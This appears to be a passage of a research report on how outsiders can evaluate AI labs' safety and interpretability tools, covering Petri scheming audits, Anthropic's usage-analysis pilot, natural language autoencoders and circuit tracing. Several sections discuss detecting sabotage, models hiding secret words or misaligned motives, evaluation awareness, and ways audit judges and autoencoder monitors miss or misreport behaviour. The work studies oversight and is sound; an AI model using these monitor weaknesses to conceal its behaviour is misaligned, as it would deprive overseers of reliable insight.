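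An early user should also write new seeds, because Anthropic's developers may have tuned the software on the built-in ones. A new seed can fail without anyone noticing, since a scenario that gives models no reason to misbehave will give every model a clean score. Anthropic suggests trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If those models don't misbehave either, the seed may not be testing anything.

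People should read some of the transcripts in full, including a random sample of those the judge didn't flag. Reading only the flagged ones catches false alarms, as it did for UK AISI, but it can't reveal sabotage that the judge missed. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune their judge because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. An evaluator can create confirmed cases, for instance by secretly instructing a target to introduce errors. Rosu and Wang planted other hidden behaviours in this way. The share of planted cases that the judge misses gives a rough idea of how much to trust it when it finds no sabotage.

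Researchers also need to run each scenario more than once. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor generates different data and user replies each time, so two runs of the same scenario may not be comparable. If someone changes one detail of a seed and the target behaves differently, the cause may be something else that the auditor generated. Fixing the system prompt and tools, as UK AISI did, removes some of this variation.

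Small updates can also change the results. Before version 3.0.6, a test crashed if the judge refused to score its transcript. In that version, Meridian Labs changed Petri to keep the transcript in the results without a score. Judges probably refuse the most harmful transcripts most often, so an average that leaves out unscored transcripts could make a model look safer than it is. Version 3.0.9 changed how the judge handles branches. The realism filter is off by default, and if its model refuses to check one of the auditor's messages, Petri lets the message through.

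A report should give the exact versions of Petri, Inspect and all three models, together with the seeds, the settings and the number of transcripts without a score. Someone with a prototype should also save a copy of the code, because the public may never get that version. Before starting, they should tell the companies whose models they plan to use. Meridian Labs warns that a provider may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, and an evaluator with only a few days of access could lose one of them to an automatic ban.

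## Studying usage data through a tool only the lab can run

Only Anthropic can run Anthropic Insights on people's conversations with Claude, whereas anyone can rerun a Petri audit with a different judge. In the 2026 pilot, only Claude read the conversations, while Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR wrote the questions and interpreted the results.

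### How a question becomes a percentage

Anthropic calls each question a "facet". Some facets are multiple choice. For example, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the exact question the Stanford group used to find out how much was at stake in the work people bring to Claude. Claude has to consider how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake would do, then pick one of five labels: ephemeral, operational, consequential, high-stakes or not applicable.

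Suppose someone asks Claude to reword an email telling a client that a delivery will be late. Claude notes that nobody can unsend the email, that a person outside the company will read it, and that a clumsy version could lose some goodwill. It answers "consequential", and the software adds one to the total for that answer. At the end of the run, the researchers get five totals.

Other facets are open-ended, such as the Stanford group's question about what goes wrong when people run into difficulty. Claude first answered a yes-or-no question, called a screener, about whether the conversation contained any friction. If it did, Claude completed the sentence "The friction occurs when". For the email, Claude might write that the assistant produced a formal letter when the user wanted two lines.

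The software converts each of these sentences into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups the sentences into clusters. Claude looks at a sample from each cluster and writes a description and a name, perhaps "Output in the wrong format".

Finally, the software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. If the minimums were 50 conversations and 30 accounts, for example, it would drop a cluster of 400 conversations from 12 people, because a description of the cluster might expose them. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) also instruct Claude to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a cluster, and a model then removes any cluster that still contains some. They use several imperfect layers because privacy is hard to guarantee mathematically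 for free text.

Readers can sometimes work out a number that the software has hidden. In Anthropic's example, the software shows that 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 have low frustration and 29% have medium, so the remaining one must have high frustration. Anthropic accepts this unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

### The pilot step by step

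1. In February 2026, Anthropic began working with the three groups. It wrote a primer on the tool, and each group submitted a proposal with its research questions and a draft set of facets.
2. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped the groups put their questions into a form the tool could run. It looked for legal risks, but says it didn't steer the groups away from findings that might embarrass the company.
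3. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The groups could read these conversations and compare them with Claude's answers. This was their last chance to change the wording.
4. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
5. Anthropic ran the questions on Claude users' conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford each got a sample from the Claude.ai chatbot. METR's came from Claude Code, and only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. All the users were on consumer plans, so the samples left out business customers.
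6. Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and altered or removed some.
7. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up, which Anthropic then checked for accuracy.

Computing was probably a small part of the cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that an example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. A run with many questions would cost more, but Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive mainly because of its measures to protect privacy and the groups' independence.

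### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic published the share of open-ended clusters that it altered or removed, along with the share of conversations they covered:

| Group | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford, not counting one withheld facet | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In a sample of 250,000 conversations, Stanford's 4.28% is about 10,700. Oxford's figures understate what it lost because they leave out the facet that Anthropic withheld entirely. If Oxford had asked ten open-ended questions with equal numbers of clusters, losing one entire question would raise its share of lost clusters from 3.33% to about 13%.

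Anthropic says it left most descriptions of misuse in the results, but Shao and colleagues at Stanford write that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which would mean the data contained almost no misuse. Anthropic's version is probably right, because Stanford's results include a cluster of users who pressured Claude to get past its refusals. Anthropic's accuracy check should have caught the discrepancy, so either the check missed it or Stanford wrote the sentence afterward.

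### The privacy test at Imperial College London

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with its privacy threat model, which listed the harms it wanted to prevent. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request, to try to identify users or cause any of the other harms. It was to act as a competent outsider who could use anything public, including the best AI models.

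The Imperial team didn't identify anyone, but it linked one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source software project, because Claude's description included phrases peculiar to that project. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, change how Claude writes the descriptions, and test future releases itself using the Imperial team's method.

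This is fairly good evidence that a curious stranger couldn't identify anyone from the published results. But Anthropic decided what would count as a breach, and it updated its list after the test. The published version says that identifying a tool is not a harm in itself. The test also didn't cover how Anthropic handles the conversations internally.

Higher minimums will protect people better but make the tool less useful for research, because rare uses of Claude will disappear from the results. Someone studying an unusual but serious harm may find there are too few cases for Anthropic to report any.

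### Stanford's findings

The Stanford group published its full paper in November 2026. The paper's best-known finding is that people bring Claude a lot of work that matters. Of the conversations that involved a task, 20% were ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes, with about 24% of those conversations rated high-stakes.

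Anthropic's summary reports that "over half of Claude conversations" involved people delegating consequential tasks, but the correct share is about 37%. The top two categories add up to 56% of the conversations that had a task to classify, and those were only 66% of all conversations (0.56 × 0.66 ≈ 0.37). The finding that Claude teaches in 67% of conversations has the same problem. Shao and colleagues counted 117,544 such conversations among the 175,000 in which Claude judged that the user was trying to learn something. They make up 47% of the whole sample.

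On Stanford's separate screener question, Claude classified 7.8% of the sampled conversations as involving a high-stakes task. The multiple-choice question implies nearly the same share, 12% of 66%, or 7.9%. So Claude answers consistently, though it could be making the same mistake both times.

Even a small error rate matters for a category this rare. If Claude flagged every high-stakes conversation but also 4% of the others, the true share of high-stakes conversations would be about 4%, and roughly half the conversations it flagged would be ordinary.

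Shao and colleagues also report that humans led the work in 72% of conversations. That figure depends heavily on how the option was worded. It was called "human leads, AI assists", but its definition was only that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". That is true of most conversations with a chatbot, including one where someone pastes in a document and lets Claude do the rest. Claude saw both the name and the definition, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which one it relied on.

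Claude found friction in 49.7% of conversations, but the definition included any back-and-forth to clarify a request, so this doesn't mean that half of all conversations went badly. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, both sides contributed, typically because the user gave too little detail and Claude then misunderstood. Shao and colleagues attribute 38.6% to Claude alone and 19.4% to the user alone. Friction was often productive, meaning it led to a clearer request or a better result. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, Claude judged the friction productive in 81.5% of cases.

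High-stakes conversations were also nearly twice as long as ephemeral ones, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that people engage more when more is at stake. The topic could also explain the difference, since legal questions, for example, may take longer to discuss whatever the stakes. To separate the effects of stakes and topic, a researcher would compare high-stakes and low-stakes conversations about the same topic. The Stanford group couldn't do that because the comparison combines the answers to three questions (stakes, topic and length), and the group's data only covers combinations of two.

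### Early results from Oxford and METR

In early December 2026, Anthropic's page about the pilot still listed the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished, so the only results available were the short summaries in its August announcement.

The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. People tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to be more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. States such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to each other much as they were in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

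These results don't show that Claude's warmth makes people happier, because cheerful people may also make Claude warmer. Claude also rated both the user's mood and its own behaviour from the same text. If a friendly tone raises both ratings, they will rise and fall together even if the user's mood and Claude's behaviour are unrelated.

METR wants to know how much time coding agents save, and whether newer models save more. It previously studied this with experiments in which developers did some tasks without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that the latest experiment became unreliable, mainly because many developers chose not to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

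With transcripts, nobody has to give up AI, but someone has to guess how long each task would have taken without it. An earlier analysis of coding transcripts, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), uses this measure:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

If a task took one hour with Claude and would have taken three without it, the factor is 3. In the pilot, Claude guesses the time without AI. Anthropic reports that newer models seem to save significantly more time than older ones, and that Claude's guesses correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study.

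The estimated savings could be wrong even if the correlation is good. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimated saving would be twice the true saving. An error like that would cancel out in a comparison of two models, so METR's comparison should be more reliable than its estimate of the total saving. But it might not cancel out if people gave the newer model different kinds of work, which is quite likely just after a release. METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic appears to be a separate project.

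### How the categories can mislead

Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use, such as the many requests for image-generation prompts that Tamkin and colleagues found, so it is a weak test of questions about professional work. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for every new set of results.

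The Stanford group's testing was careful but small. For each facet, its researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until all ten matched. Because they improved the wording using these same conversations, the perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be on new ones. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

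They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether Claude used the full range of answers. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if Claude always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives every answer equally often. The question about stakes scored 0.75, so Claude was distinguishing between conversations in some way. The score doesn't show that its answers were correct, because random labels would score close to 1.

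If a question doesn't allow the answer "none" or "can't tell", Claude will make up an answer. Anthropic gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still and so dislikes running. The problem is worse when the question is about harm. If researchers ask, for every conversation, what Claude did wrong, they will get a long list of mostly trivial faults.

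Stanford's question about politeness had no such option, and Claude classified 81.5% of users as "blunt". The definition covered any request without softening language, so someone who types "capital of Peru" counts as blunt. The result reflects how people type into a chatbot more than their manners, and Shao and colleagues sensibly put it in an appendix.

Cluster descriptions tend to overstate problems, partly because the tool's instructions tell Claude to slightly prefer descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. This helps Anthropic find misuse, but ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". The description also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster, so a typical conversation may be much milder.

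The sizes of open-ended clusters aren't reliable either. If Anthropic ran the tool again on the same conversations, it would get different clusters. One topic may be split across several clusters, and a conversation about two topics counts towards only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. It recommends using multiple-choice questions to measure how common something is, and open-ended ones to learn what each category contains.

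Claude is also reading conversations that it or a closely related model took part in. Shao and colleagues' finding that users caused 19.4% of the friction relies on Claude's account of who was to blame. Claude may be too easy on itself or, given its tendency to find fault, too hard on itself. The published accuracy figures don't settle this. Tamkin and colleagues found that the tool recovered the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, but they didn't test its judgements about emotions or Claude's behaviour. Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the 94% figure in support of such judgements, which include most of what Oxford is studying.

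### Which errors outsiders can find

Outsiders can check some of the work because Anthropic released the results the groups received and Stanford published its questions. The released data has only 2,077 rows, according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article from Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software.

| Possible error | What an outsider can do | What only Anthropic can do |
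|---|---|---|
| A percentage of the wrong total | Recalculate it from the published counts | Nothing more is needed |
| A leading question, or one without a "none" option | Spot it in the published wording | Run a better question on the same conversations |
| An exaggerated description | Compare it with the multiple-choice answers for the same cluster | Compare it with the conversations |
| Unstable clusters | Treat small differences in size with suspicion | Repeat the run and measure how much changes |
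| A link explained by a third factor | Suggest the factor | Produce a table that includes it |
| Wrong labels on individual conversations | Test the question on public conversations | Measure the error rate on Claude's own traffic |
| A biased sample, or a mistake in the run | Very little | Check its records |
| A finding lost through redaction | See how much is missing | Reread what it removed |

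Anthropic can do the things in the last column, but it may not have done them. Its own researchers don't read the conversations either, so a mislabelled conversation may go unnoticed, and the error will look like a real finding.

A future partner could check Claude's labelling with little work. It could write a few hundred artificial conversations, decide the correct labels in advance and ask Anthropic to mix the conversations into the sample. Anthropic could then report how Claude labelled them without revealing anything about real users. The check would work best if the conversations resembled Claude's real traffic more closely than WildChat does.

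Anthropic could also run an open-weight model from another developer on its own servers and have it answer the same questions, so that no conversation leaves the company. If the two models disagreed about who caused the friction, readers would know not to rely on that result. Researchers could do some of this checking without Anthropic by recruiting Claude users willing to share their conversations and asking them what they were trying to do and how they felt. Volunteers wouldn't be typical users, but they could say whether Claude had understood them.

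## Comparing the internal and public versions

Anthropic Insights has no public version, but labs have released many other tools. The public version of a tool usually runs on a smaller model than the internal version does, and it may lack some of the data, tests or software. Anyone who tests the public version needs to know how far it differs from the internal one before applying the results to the lab's work.

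### Five things to compare

An outsider can estimate the gap from published material by asking five questions:

- Which model does the tool run on? Note its name and size, and the layer the tool reads.
- How large are the trained parts? Many interpretability tools contain components that the lab had to train, and bigger ones can usually pick up more.
- Which data and test cases come with it? An outsider should find out whether they could rerun the lab's own tests.
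- What software comes with it? A lab may release the code for using a tool but keep the code for training or evaluating one.
- How long was the delay? Count the days from the earliest known internal use to the day anyone could download the tool.

The answers don't combine into a single score, because how much each one matters depends on what the outsider wants to do. Someone checking a claim about Claude's internals needs Claude's activations, but a researcher who wants to improve the method may need only the training code and a small open model.

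### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a written description. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so Anthropic tests whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two models used for this. The activation verbaliser takes an activation and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The activation reconstructor takes only that text and predicts the original activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

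An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so training begins with examples. Anthropic cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser and the reconstructor both learn from these guesses, then train together without examples. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its description helps the reconstructor reproduce the original activation more closely.

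Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E means the average over many activations. The numerator is the NLA's error, and the denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation. If these errors are 0.3 and 1, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the guesses, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

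Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language, and they found some of these pairs when they searched for them.

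Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for suspicions that Claude doesn't express. *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLA descriptions indicated Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In another test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without seeing that model's training data. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools.

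### How circuit tracing and Gemma Scope 2 work

An NLA describes one activation at a time, whereas circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, which shows some of the steps between a prompt and the model's next word. A model's own units are hard to interpret because each one has many unrelated functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a "transcoder", a set of substitute units called features that imitate part of the model's computation. Only a few features are active at once, and researchers can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The graph shows the active features, with an arrow wherever one affects another.

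In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". They needed this check because the graph describes the substitute model, which may not work the same way as Claude. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

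Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 contains transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features. The collection covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes tools for the chat versions. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing the collection involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. Few universities could do that, so the trained components are probably more useful to outsiders than the code would be.

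### How large the gaps are

| | NLAs | Circuit tracing | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | Several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not stated |
| Public model | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at launch | All sizes of Gemma 3 |
| Trained parts | Internal: two models built from Claude. Public: two built from each open model | Internal: up to 30 million features. Public: now up to 2.5 million for Gemma 2 2B | Public: over 1 trillion parameters in total |
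| Data and tests | Internal: about 95% general text, the rest Claude transcripts. Public: half chat in the final stage of training | A public tutorial repeats some of the Claude findings on open models | Trained tools for both base and chat models |
| Software | Training code and a browser demo, but not the evaluation code | A library, with the graph viewer from the original papers | A browser demo |

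For NLAs, the largest gap is the model. Public access to Opus 4.6 isn't always enough to reproduce the behaviour Anthropic studied. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward. But the result depended on small details of how the researchers ran the model, and they report that it apparently can't be replicated through the public interface.

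The training code, however, is useful to outsiders. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports training an NLA for a newer model than any Anthropic had covered, with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 78%. The main obstacle is the computing power required. For Gemma 3 27B, the final stage of Anthropic's training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

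Anthropic's largest transcoder for circuit tracing in Claude has 30 million features, 12 times as many as the 2.5 million in the largest public one for Gemma 2 2B. This probably overstates the gap, because a more capable model is likely to need more features. A more informative comparison would be how often each transcoder-based substitute predicts the same next token as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues report 50% agreement for their best transcoder on a small research model.

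The public library also started with a different type of transcoder. A feature in Anthropic's version can affect every later layer, whereas a feature in the public Gemma graphs affected only its own layer. Anthropic had taken the Gemma transcoders from the first Gemma Scope, so outsiders trying its method on Gemma relied on a rival's components. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, later announced cross-layer versions for both original models. The library has since added Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* (2025).

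Outsiders have also tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that cross-layer transcoders can find real structure in a model. It also reports hints that they may break a computation down differently from how the model does. This possible difference is a reason to repeat a check like the Dallas one on every new model.

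Outsiders can study Gemma with almost the same access as Google DeepMind, because they have both the model and the Gemma Scope 2 tools trained on it. But Google's flagship Gemini models are closed. The Gemma Scope 2 announcement doesn't mention any tools for Gemini, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Google DeepMind has larger versions of the tools for those models, different tools or none. Nanda's proposal in July 2026 to build a J-lens for Gemini suggests that the company didn't yet have one.

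### How long outsiders waited

Labs rarely announce when they start using a tool, so the table counts from the earliest date by which each lab had clearly used it or shown it to someone.

| Tool | Earliest dated sign of internal use | Public release | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 29 September 2025: release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had assessed with it | 6 October 2025 | 1 + 6 = 7 days |
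| J-lens | 31 May 2026 at the latest: discussions with the two neuroscientists | 6 July 2026 | 30 + 6 = 36 days |
| Circuit tracing | 27 March 2025: papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 May 2025 | 4 + 30 + 29 = 63 days |
| NLAs | 5 February 2026: release of Claude Opus 4.6, after the audit | 7 May 2026 | 23 + 31 + 30 + 7 = 91 days |
| Gemma Scope 2 | None known | 19 December 2025 | Unknown |

The real delays were longer, since each lab must have developed its tool before the date in the second column. The figures are also a poor basis for ranking the tools, because Petri's seven-day figure may only mean that Anthropic said less about its earlier use of the tool.

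These delays also run only until the public version came out. Outsiders who want the NLA for Claude are still waiting. Featherless, a hosting company, has a listing, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* (2026), that dates the public Qwen verbaliser to 16 March, 52 days before the release, so some of the 91 days may have been spent finishing the paper. This is weak evidence, since the date may only record when someone created the file's page.

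The delay matters most when a lab relies on a tool for a decision. Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of the models Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before outsiders could test the released version. Most of the detailed outside tests appeared between July and October 2026.

### What outsiders found in the public NLAs

Anthropic warned from the start that NLAs invent details. One description of an activation from a poem about a carrot included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for their themes, to trust a claim more if it recurs across neighbouring words, and to check important findings by other means. Outsiders wanted to know how common invented details are, and whether a high reconstruction score rules them out.

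*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to write false statements about each passage instead of sensible guesses. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5 7B on these statements, then ran the usual reconstruction training. The NLA reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though a judge model rated 99.3% of its statements implausible.

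The normal NLA wasn't very accurate either. The judge rated 21% of its claims plausible before the reconstruction training and 7.6% afterwards. The researchers used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard set-up, so a full-scale NLA might do better.

One possible explanation is that a few accurate words are enough to rebuild most of the activation. Even the NLA with the bad start usually described the end of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the reconstructor depends mainly on the part of the description about the last word. Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every example, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. It was the same every time, so it didn't help tell activations apart.

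Denamganaï also gives a more general proof. Suppose that an NLA consistently writes "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and that its reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the description gets the wrong animal. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

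Denamganaï tested the public NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on about 95 real conversations each. A judge model read an NLA's description and then tried to tell a true account of the conversation from several similar false ones. A score of 0% meant the description helped no more than one from another conversation, and 100% meant the judge always chose correctly. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

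Conversations are an easy test because a person could read them instead. An NLA would be more valuable if it revealed something that the text doesn't, so Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions showed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect this, but the hint never appeared in the NLAs' descriptions.

Lek, Xia and colleagues examined all four public NLAs in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). They split each description into separate claims and had a judge model compare these with the original text. They also tested whether a judge could use the description to choose the real continuation of the text from ten options.

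| NLA for | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Correct choice of continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be very informative even when most of its claims are wrong. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives several wrong names but correctly indicates that the text is about someone's real name.

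Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs of their own, in which false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The cause of this difference is unclear.

Another researcher, working with an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B, tried to fix the problem by changing the reward. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions had no support in the text, yet the reconstructor relied on them. Swapping these details for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while changing the general themes lowered it by only 0.072. Apparently, a wrong name can still convey something useful, such as that the text mentions a man.

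The researcher then added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the text. Over 800 further training steps, the share of names and numbers that appeared in the text rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. This shows that false details aren't necessary for that level of reconstruction. But the reward only checks for exact matches, so a verbaliser could earn it by copying names without getting better at describing what the model does with them. Lek and colleagues warn that training against the source text could bias descriptions away from what the activation alone contains. They propose a different training signal, which slowed the growth of false claims in three models while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

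The public NLAs can still reveal things a model is hiding. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and gave the difference to the NLA. For most of the models, the secret word appeared in the NLA's descriptions, even though the prompts had nothing to do with it.

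In a harder test, an AI agent had to work out what three misaligned models had been trained on. It scored 2.67 out of 5 on average with the NLA and 1.80 when it could only question the models. However, an older technique that needs no training scored 3.55.

### Do the results apply to Claude?

The argument about reconstruction scores applies equally to Claude's NLAs and the public ones, because Anthropic trains both for the same goal. A high FVE is therefore not evidence that a description of Claude's activations is true. The error rates, however, can vary from model to model.

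Anthropic's figures suggest that the NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate than the public ones but still often wrong. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about a person or other named thing, and 24% of those about finer details. The text supported about 24% of all claims from the public NLAs for the two largest models. The comparison is rough because the teams used different grading methods. Errors also may not keep falling as models grow, since the NLA for the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the one for Gemma 3 27B.

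The reconstruction scores don't predict accuracy across models either. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of 0.61, while the small Qwen NLA had a higher FVE of 0.70 even though almost all of its claims were implausible.

Another outside result may matter more for audits. Anthropic typically builds an NLA from an early version of a Claude model and then uses it on related versions. It reports that this works well but says it hasn't studied this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the same practice on open models. NLAs for Qwen and Gemma mostly worked about as well on lightly retrained versions, but the Qwen NLA was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had gone through much more training. The Llama NLA's FVE fell by an average of 0.31 when the prompts concerned the secret word. That is worrying because Llama was the largest model in the study, and the loss was greatest on the behaviour an auditor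 would want to examine.

Some evidence also suggests that models represent concepts in similar ways. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* mapped 45 features from Qwen into Gemma's activations and had Gemma's verbaliser describe them. The descriptions were much closer to those from Qwen's own verbaliser than to descriptions of random directions. This makes it a little more likely that lessons from open models apply to Claude, but similar representations don't imply similar error rates.

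Anthropic could settle much of this without releasing any part of Claude by running the Claude NLA on a few hundred public conversations and publishing every description. Outsiders could then check the claims as Lek and colleagues did and repeat Denamganaï's test with the judge model, since both need only the descriptions and the original text. If about three-quarters of the claims were unsupported, the public results would apply to the Claude NLA too. A much lower figure would suggest that a larger model or better training helps.

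The bad-start experiment would be more expensive to repeat, but Anthropic could do it on a smaller model such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Outsiders would also need a list of every lead the NLAs produced, including those that led to no finding, to judge how useful NLAs are in audits. The discovery about Russian answers was impressive and had independent support, but readers can't tell how many other leads the auditors had to check before finding one that was right.

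### The labs' reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic has an obvious reason not to release its NLAs for Claude, since both parts start as copies of Claude and publishing them would give away something close to the model itself. Transcoders and J-lenses contain much less of the original model, but outsiders couldn't use them on Claude without its activations. Anthropic's general reasons for withholding safety material, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, also apply here.

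Small public versions also have advantages. Anyone can generate attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on chips that Google provides for free. Fewer people could try the method on a larger model, so finding its faults would probably take longer.

These reasons justify only part of the gap. Lek and colleagues note that Anthropic hasn't released its evaluation code for NLAs, so they could only check that their results roughly matched the company's. That code shouldn't reveal Claude's weights, although it may need cleaning up before outsiders can run it. Keeping the model secret also doesn't require withholding error rates or a sample of descriptions generated from public text. Outside auditors could check anything too sensitive to publish if they had the deep, secure access that Brundage and colleagues propose.

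Anthropic deserves credit for releasing enough to let outsiders find these problems. Outside researchers could train new NLAs, change the starting examples and test new rewards only because they had the training code. Google DeepMind has been generous with Gemma, but outsiders can't use that release to test claims about Gemini.

### What a release note should state

The model card for one of the public NLAs, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, is a good start. It names the model, the layer, the training data and the licence, and gives an FVE of 0.752. But that score comes from the training data, and the card doesn't mention how often the descriptions are wrong or how the NLA differs from the ones for Claude. A fuller note would state:

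- The models and layers on which the lab uses the tool, next to those in the release. If a lab won't name an internal model, it can at least say that one exists.
- The size of the trained parts and the amount of training in each version.
- Any differences in the training data, such as the larger share of chat in the public NLAs.
- Which published results an outsider can rerun, and what is missing for the others.
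- Error rates for both versions on the same public examples. For an NLA, this means the share of false claims as well as the FVE. It should also include a score from a reconstructor that didn't train with the verbaliser, a comparison that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses.
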